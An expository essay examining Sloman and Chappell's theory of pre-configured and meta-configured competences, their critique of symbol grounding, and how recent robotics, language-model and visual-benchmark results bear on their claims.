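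They illustrated the difference with two gear wheels. If the wheels are some distance apart on a box that hides the mechanism, the only way to find out whether turning one will turn the other is to try it. If the teeth of the two wheels mesh, an adult can see that turning one clockwise will turn the other anticlockwise. A tooth on the first wheel will push a tooth on the second, as long as both are rigid and neither can pass through the other.

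The condition about rigidity matters because wheels of soft clay would squash, and a child learns which materials squash by handling them. So Kantian understanding gives certainty about what follows from an assumption, but often relies on Humean learning for the assumption itself. Sloman and Chappell expected many kinds of understanding to begin as Humean and become more Kantian. For example, a very young child may pull a blanket to get a toy lying beyond it. Later the child sees that the blanket can't bring the toy closer, and pulls the string attached to the toy instead.

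Sloman and Chappell went too far in claiming that experimenting provides no stronger evidence than watching, only more evidence in less time. This is true in their example, where the wind happens to do exactly what an experimenter would have done. But a barometer regularly falls before a storm, and someone who only watched might never discover that the fall doesn't cause the storm. Pushing the needle down by hand would soon show this.

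Chappell and Sloman listed three kinds of behaviour that they would expect from an animal with meta-configured, Kantian competences:

- It explores new objects, or the new parts of objects, in particular.
- It starts exploring again when something that looks familiar behaves unexpectedly.
- It uses what it has learned about a property or material in situations that look very different.

Chappell and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Laura Schulz and others in which children saw that certain blocks stuck magnetically to a board. The children tested new blocks more thoroughly if blocks of the same category had behaved differently. In 2012, Chappell and colleagues knew of no study of whether other animals spontaneously carry out such tests, although rats and octopuses had explored in ways that looked similar.

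The first two behaviours aren't conclusive, because a Humean learner that attended to surprises would also show them. The third is better evidence, but it is hard to know how different two situations look to a crow. Success on the first attempt would be more convincing if a small change in structure reversed the right answer. With three meshed gears in a row, for example, the last turns the same way as the first, and with four it turns the opposite way. If an animal that had only seen two gears got both cases right on the first attempt, its success would be hard to explain by correlation.

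### What the rover would have to learn

Chappell and colleagues use a hypothetical Mars rover to show how a designer might combine the two kinds of competence. Besides its built-in grasp and safe load, the rover would need perception good enough to notice the results of its own actions. It might then push loose gravel around, learn to tell the gravel's movement from its own, and discover how to make a stable heap.

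At first it would have to learn separately how to handle each new material. Eventually it might form two categories, things to scoop and things to grasp. After that, it would only have to decide which category a new material belonged to. The practical benefit of a meta-configured competence is that earlier learning makes later learning easier.

General categories can also be dangerous. Suppose the rover learned to recognise safe ground from a few visible features instead of continually probing the surface. If it then mistook a dark hole for a dark rock, it could be lost. Chappell and colleagues conclude that a designer should limit generalisation where a false match could do serious harm and encourage it where mistakes do little harm. Because the rover has no parents to protect it, they suggest that it practise near a known, safe place before working further away.

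They also wanted the rover to notice when it didn't know enough. If a rock looked solid but crumbled in its grip, the rover should investigate. They wrote in 2012 that no plausible working model could yet monitor its own uncertainty in this way. This was a large gap in the design, because a rover that can't tell when its categories have failed will keep using them.

### A genome with gaps to fill

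Sloman's "meta-configured genome" of 2020, which he developed with Chappell, gives genes a larger part in later development. In the earlier theory, the genome could contribute mainly by supplying the initial competences and ways of learning. Sloman now proposed that some genes take effect later and supply general patterns with gaps, which the individual fills with what it has already learned. He calls the learned information "parameters", the programming term for values a procedure receives when it runs. In the language example, a pattern for grammar might become active after the child had learned some words, and produce different results in Finnish and in English.

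On this theory, children can develop abilities that were impossible for their parents, even though their genes are much the same. A child who uses a computer at three gains information that its grandparents never had at that age, and later stages of development use that information. When these children grow up, they change the environment in which the next generation develops.

Sloman's most dramatic example is the sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua created after schools brought them together. He takes it as evidence that children create languages cooperatively and don't simply learn them. Ann Senghas and colleagues found that the first generation of signers tended to use a single gesture to show both how something moved and where it went, while children who joined later usually used separate signs. The later signers clearly added structure that the first generation had rarely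 used. But that doesn't show that genes became active at the right moment to supply the structure, because children who simply prefer small, reusable signs might have done the same.

Sloman called these ideas "still far too schematic". He left future research to find the physical mechanism that combines a late genetic pattern with information the child has already learned. Until someone finds it, the 2020 theory explains much the same facts as the 2007 theory but makes an extra assumption about genes.

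### Is anything innate?

Many developmental biologists would object to the idea of a pre-configured competence. Blumberg (2022) argues in *Development evolving* that "inborn", "hardwired" and "genetically determined" are poor descriptions of instincts, including the instinct to migrate. These behaviours develop in each individual, and calling them innate can discourage people from asking how.

What looks like a typical precocial skill can depend on experience before birth or hatching, which is easy to miss. Newly hatched mallard ducklings prefer the call of a mallard mother to that of a hen, even if they have never heard either. When the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb prevented some ducklings from making sounds in the egg and kept them apart from others, they did not show the normal preference. They had needed to hear duckling calls, which they normally hear from themselves and their siblings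 before hatching.

Sloman and Chappell's 2007 definition partly meets this objection, because it allowed a pre-configured competence to depend on standard features of the environment, such as the sounds a duckling hears in the egg. They also preferred "built-in" to "innate", and defined "built-in" as largely independent of experience. That definition fits the ducklings only if "experience" means experience that differs from one normal individual to another.

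Sloman and Chappell's best reply is therefore to drop any claim that genes alone produce a competence, and to define the two kinds by what happens when the environment varies. A pre-configured competence turns out much the same across the range of conditions in which the species normally lives, while a meta-configured one varies with what the individual has learned. *Rules and Reciprocity* describes how development can reach the same result by different paths. For instance, a young rat that has gone hungry catches up with the normal growth curve once it has enough food. A biologist can measure this stability without deciding how much of it comes from genes.

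If they replied this way, Sloman and Chappell would have to give up their terms "genetically determined" and "hard-wired". They would also have to specify which range of conditions they meant, since a competence that is stable in every normal nest may fail in a laboratory. And because stability comes in degrees, it would no longer mark a sharp break between the two kinds of competence, so they would have to look for that break in how the learning works.

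## Must meaning and knowledge come from experience?

Sloman and Chappell also used newborn animals to argue against a theory of meaning. According to this theory, which they called symbol grounding, an individual gets all its concepts by abstracting them from instances it has sensed. It would get "horse", for example, by seeing many horses and keeping what they have in common. Sloman and Chappell traced the idea to the empiricist philosophers and thought Kant had refuted it. Their own argument goes roughly like this:

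- A newborn deer can see, find a nipple and run with the herd within hours.
- To do this, it needs information about the things around it, such as where its mother is.
- It hasn't had time to abstract the necessary concepts from instances.
- So some of the meaning in the deer's head doesn't come from its own experience.

A critic could deny that the fawn has concepts and suggest that a large moving shape triggers walking and warm skin triggers sucking. This explanation is harder to believe when a fawn finds its way round a fallen branch to keep up with its mother. The argument also covers only the fawn's own experience, not that of its ancestors, which natural selection may have turned into the fawn's abilities. One case of unlearned meaning is enough to refute a theory about all meaning, but it doesn't show how much human meaning is unlearned.

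### Meaning from structure

Sloman and Chappell's alternative, symbol attachment, comes from mathematical logic. A model of a set of axioms is any collection of things and relations that makes all the axioms true. A few axioms usually have many models. Each new axiom that doesn't follow from the others rules out some of these models, so the symbols' meanings become more specific without anyone pointing to what they refer to.

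They give no worked example, but a simple one would involve a robot that has one symbol for a relation between two things and can apply it only to a cup, a book and a box. There are nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and the relation may or may not hold for each, so the symbol has 2^9 = 512 possible interpretations.

| What the robot adds | Interpretations left |
|---|---|
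| Nothing yet | 512 |
| Nothing has the relation to itself | 64 |
| If x has it to y, then y doesn't have it to x | 27 |
| If x has it to y and y has it to z, then x has it to z | 19 |
| Any two different things have it one way round or the other | 6 |
| The camera shows the cup on the book | 3 |
| The camera shows the book on the box | 1 |

The robot relies mostly on the axioms here, which shows one sense in which symbols could get most of their meaning from formal structure, as Sloman and Chappell claim. But the example assumes that the robot's words for the cup, the book and the box already refer to the right things. The axioms also fit "is newer than" as well as they fit "is above", and only the link with the camera favours "is above".

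Sloman and Chappell call such links bridging rules, an idea they take from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They also draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson's point that causes can help to pick out individuals. For example, two identical cups fit the same description, but only one reflected the light that reached the camera.

This account suits scientific terms well. The word "neutrino" got its meaning from physicists' theory of how such a particle would behave, not from anyone looking at neutrinos. Experiments connected the theory to events physicists could detect. In AISB Quarterly, Sloman and Chappell suggest that this is how altricial learners can develop theories about things they can't observe.

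### What Harnad allowed

Sloman and Chappell were arguing against the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition would lead only to more symbols, and he thought all of Chinese literature would be no more help. His solution was to start with detectors that pick out categories, such as horses, from sensory input. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and other symbols get their meaning from combinations of them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "horse with stripes".

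A fawn with an inborn nipple detector would fit Harnad's theory, so the deer doesn't refute it. He describes the detectors as "learned and innate" and says that some may be inborn, although evolution could hardly have anticipated every category people need. But he called his paper "frankly empiricist", which may explain why Sloman and Chappell read him as they did. They also suspected that many AI researchers who talked about symbol grounding really meant something like symbol attachment.

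There is still disagreement about how much contact with the world a set of symbols needs. Harnad requires every symbol either to have a detector or to get its meaning from symbols that do, which works better for the symbol "zebra" than for "neutrino". But he also has a good objection to symbol attachment, which is that people who wanted to connect symbols to the world "in the right way" were leaving out most of the problem. The robot's one-line bridging rule, for example, depends on a whole visual system to recognise that one thing is resting on another.

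A language model trained only on text is in almost the same position as Harnad's learner with a library of Chinese literature. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave such models a few examples of what a word like "left" meant in a small grid drawn with text characters. The largest model, GPT-3, could often apply related words that weren't in the examples, such as "right", and it did something similar with colours. Smaller models struggled. This is roughly what symbol attachment predicts, because a few examples were enough to fix the meaning of a structure that the model already had.

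Harnad could reply that the grid was made of symbols, and that their meaning was in the heads of the people reading them. Sloman had already rejected this kind of objection in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), arguing that suitably programmed computers can understand the symbols they manipulate, and that whether they "really" understand is only a question about definitions.

### Too many interpretations

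Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that structure can never determine what words refer to. Suppose "cup" refers to the Moon, "book" to the Eiffel Tower and "box" to a particular herring. The robot's symbol can then stand for a relation that the Moon has to both the tower and the herring, and that the tower has to the herring. All the axioms are still true, and so is "the cup is above the book". Adding more axioms doesn't help, because a philosopher can reinterpret those too.

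People who worked on meaning in machines knew of the difficulty. One speaker on a 1983 panel with Sloman accepted that any interesting formal system has infinitely many models, but expected most of them to fail further conditions. Sloman and Chappell admit that axioms usually leave some ambiguity, and rely on bridging rules and causal links to reduce it.

Putnam had an answer to that as well. If someone adds the rule that "cup" refers to whatever causes the robot's cup signals, the rule is just another sentence, and "causes" needs an interpretation too. The philosopher David Lewis replied in 1984 that reference depends on whether the causal connection exists, not on whether a sentence about it comes out true. For example, the robot's gripper closes on the cup and not on the Moon, however anyone interprets its symbols.

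So Sloman and Chappell can answer Putnam if their bridging rules are working machinery, such as a camera and a gripper, but not if the rules are only more sentences. This answer creates a problem for their theory, though, because it means that perception and action do something structure could never do, however many interpretations the axioms rule out. That is especially awkward for Sloman, who had titled a 1987 paper *Reference without causal links*.

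### A robot with the abilities of a newborn deer

Sloman and Chappell claimed in 2005 that nobody yet knew how to design a robot with the abilities of a newborn deer.

Engineers can now get robots to walk and run. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the chip maker Nvidia simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once. Reinforcement learning produced a controller for flat ground in under four minutes and one for uneven ground in twenty, and the skill transferred to a real robot. In 2025 Yuntao Ma and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, used simulation to train a four-legged robot with an arm to play badminton with people. The robot has to track the shuttlecock while moving.

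These robots have precocial skills in Sloman and Chappell's sense, since they can walk the first time they touch real ground. Yet the skills come from reinforcement learning. Sloman and Chappell thought this gradual method needed something more powerful alongside it, but its slowness matters much less when a computer can run thousands of simulated trials in parallel before the robot takes a real step. The engineers still supplied a great deal, including the body, the simulated physics and the rewards.

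Robots can also cope with some unfamiliar places. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that robots using its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. π0.5 is a robot foundation model, a large network trained on data from many robots and tasks.

But a deer's abilities also have to work together. A fawn that is sucking must stop when the herd runs. Menik and Jayalath (2026) observe in *Beyond Tasks* that robot learning has produced many skills that carry over to new tasks, but that researchers have paid less attention to how a robot stays responsive as competing demands change. Older robot pets such as Sony's AIBO did some of this, largely through behaviour that engineers had designed. Menik and Jayalath propose studying the problem in robot pets, partly because a pet doesn't need to handle objects precisely. Sloman and Chappell's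 claim is therefore out of date for running over rough ground, but still seems about right for a deer's abilities working together.

### An infant-like robot that learns to talk

Sloman and Chappell also claimed that no learning mechanism known at the time could turn an infant-like robot into a talkative child. Language models have since learned to converse in dozens of languages, mostly by predicting text. This is strong evidence against the broader idea that a learner needs inherited machinery specifically for language.

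It doesn't refute the claim as Sloman and Chappell worded it, because no language model started as an infant-like robot and learned by living with people. Developmental AI does try to build machines that learn this way, but it was far from that goal two years ago. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) wrote that such systems had not surpassed children younger than toddlers, and listed speech and nonverbal communication among the remaining gaps.

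The amount of data also differs. A child may hear around 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 100,000 times as much.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used a general learning method to train a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn at times between the ages of six and 25 months, with transcripts of what people said. When the network had to match each of 22 words to one of four pictures, it was right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A general method can evidently learn some word meanings from a small part of what one child sees and hears. But the network didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, and it couldn't talk.

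A narrower version of the claim therefore still holds, that nobody has shown how a machine could become a fluent speaker with only as much experience as a child gets. If Sloman and Chappell are right, the machine would need much richer inherited ways of learning. Alternatively, it might need only a better general method of learning.

### New combinations from gradual learning

Sloman and Chappell claimed that gradual changes to weights or probabilities "do not suffice" for learning that combines old pieces in new ways, because the learner must be able to refer to each stored chunk separately. This is a claim about what a kind of mechanism can do at all, so a later machine could refute it by learning this way using only such changes.

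Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested this kind of combination in 2023 with an invented language. One made-up word might stand for a red circle and another for "do it three times". They trained a standard neural network on many such languages by gradually changing its weights, then fixed the weights and gave it a few examples from a new language. The network followed new combinations of instructions about as well as people did. But in a related test, it failed completely when the right answer was longer than any it had been trained on.

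The claim is false if it means that a system produced by gradual weight changes can't combine pieces immediately. But Sloman and Chappell were right that combining pieces is a different process from changing weights. The network's weights didn't change during the test. It used the examples in its input, and had a mechanism for referring back to each one separately.

Stefik and Price point out that language models can't learn during an interaction except by using what is in the current context. Once that context is gone, the model loses what it learned unless someone retrains it or it has saved the result elsewhere, as skill-library systems do. A narrower claim still looks sound, that lasting one-shot learning needs something besides gradual weight changes.

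### Necessity and impossibility

In 2020 Sloman claimed that neural networks can't discover that something is impossible or necessary, "insofar as they express only statistical regularities". In his example, a young child can understand that two solid linked rings can't be separated by moving them around. Such knowledge is certain, and it is also useful because it saves an animal from searching through actions that can't work.

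Sloman was right that observing a regularity doesn't prove that exceptions are impossible. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers can't lie off a particular line. Computers had checked trillions of these zeros without finding an exception, but mathematicians still had no proof.

They finally got one in November 2026, with the help of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, and formally verified, AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Lean is a language in which computers can check proofs. A network may have learned to write proofs from patterns in existing mathematics, but a proof's conclusion follows from its steps, however common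 or rare they are.

Sloman could reply that a network which produces a valid proof expresses more than statistical regularities, especially when it is paired with a proof checker. The "insofar as" would then protect his claim from this counterexample, but it would no longer rule out anything today's networks do. If he meant that networks trained on statistical patterns can't help to discover necessary truths, he was wrong.

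Sloman was more interested, however, in an older kind of mathematics. Ancient geometers and young children could see, without modern logic, that certain arrangements were impossible, and he thought nobody understood how their brains did it. Proofs written in Lean are little help in understanding this ability. Tests of vision are more relevant, and AI still makes odd mistakes on them.

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text. But the best models made few errors, and the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. One question is how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Answering it is very different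 from seeing that two linked rings can't be separated.

Some of the tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) are closer, since they require a model to count separate regions or connected shapes. In July 2026, people scored 96.1 per cent overall, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 per cent. When counting connected shapes, the six models together gave 2 correct answers out of 30. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these scores are already out of date. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes the newer model, which led outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed a rival in colour perception. Several areas remained difficult, including tracking and understanding space.

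The failures may have more to do with seeing than with reasoning about what is seen. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts at visual questions. It attributed 53 per cent to errors of perception, such as mistakes about geometry or which way something was facing, 41 per cent to failures to infer something hidden, and only 5 per cent to failures of abstract reasoning. These results support a modest version of Sloman's claim, that models can be excellent at formal proof and still unreliable at judging the layout of a simple scene. They don't show that a neural network could never do what the child does with the rings.

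### Does pre-training correspond to evolution?

Language models and robot foundation models go through pre-training, a long period of general training, before they take on particular tasks. If pre-training corresponds to evolution, a model starts those tasks having already inherited a great deal, like a newborn deer. But pre-training may instead correspond to an individual's learning, in which case the model is more like a learner that started blank and learned for longer than any childhood could last.

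The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for more built-in structure. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he treats an agent's cognition as a function of its innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge and its experience. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero learned Go "starting *tabula rasa*". Marcus replied that its designers had built in the rules, the board and a method of searching through possible moves. They had also built in a way to exploit the Go board's symmetry, but left it out for chess.

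Some of this structure later turned out to be unnecessary. In 2019 Silver and others introduced MuZero, which learned its own model of each game instead of using the rules to plan ahead. It played Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level. But its designers kept the built-in search, so Marcus was at least partly right. Like Sloman and Chappell, he also thinks much of what animals inherit consists of ways to learn.

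The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals learn quickly because evolution has already provided most of what they need, and that much of what AI researchers call learning is closer to evolution. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly called pre-training a "crappy" kind of evolution. Zador also stressed how small the genome is. The human genome has about three billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, over 1,300 times as much. A model therefore has room for a vast number of particular facts, while the genome can hold only compact rules for building a brain.

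Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. But he doesn't think pre-training on human text is the answer either. In 2025 he and Silver argued that future agents should learn mainly from their own continuing experience.

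Marcus and Zador would expect a machine with the right initial structure to need far less experience than one without it. Sutton and Silver would expect any such advantage to shrink as computing power and experience grow, until the built-in structure becomes a limitation. Sloman and Chappell had a similar worry about skills fixed too early.

Marcus would expect a machine that already represents objects and places to adapt better when its surroundings change, because the new surroundings would still contain objects and places. Sutton and Silver would expect a machine that never stops learning to adapt best. Both sides therefore have reason to expect a model that knows only its training data and can't keep learning to struggle in new situations, so its failures there don't show which side is right.

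Pre-training may correspond to different things in different machines. Sloman and Chappell argued that inheritance works only for what stays the same. Gravity and a robot's own legs stay much the same, so learning to walk in simulation is a fairly good counterpart to evolution. The text used to pre-train a language model also contains news, fashions and the names of prime ministers, which no genome could supply and a child has to learn from other people.
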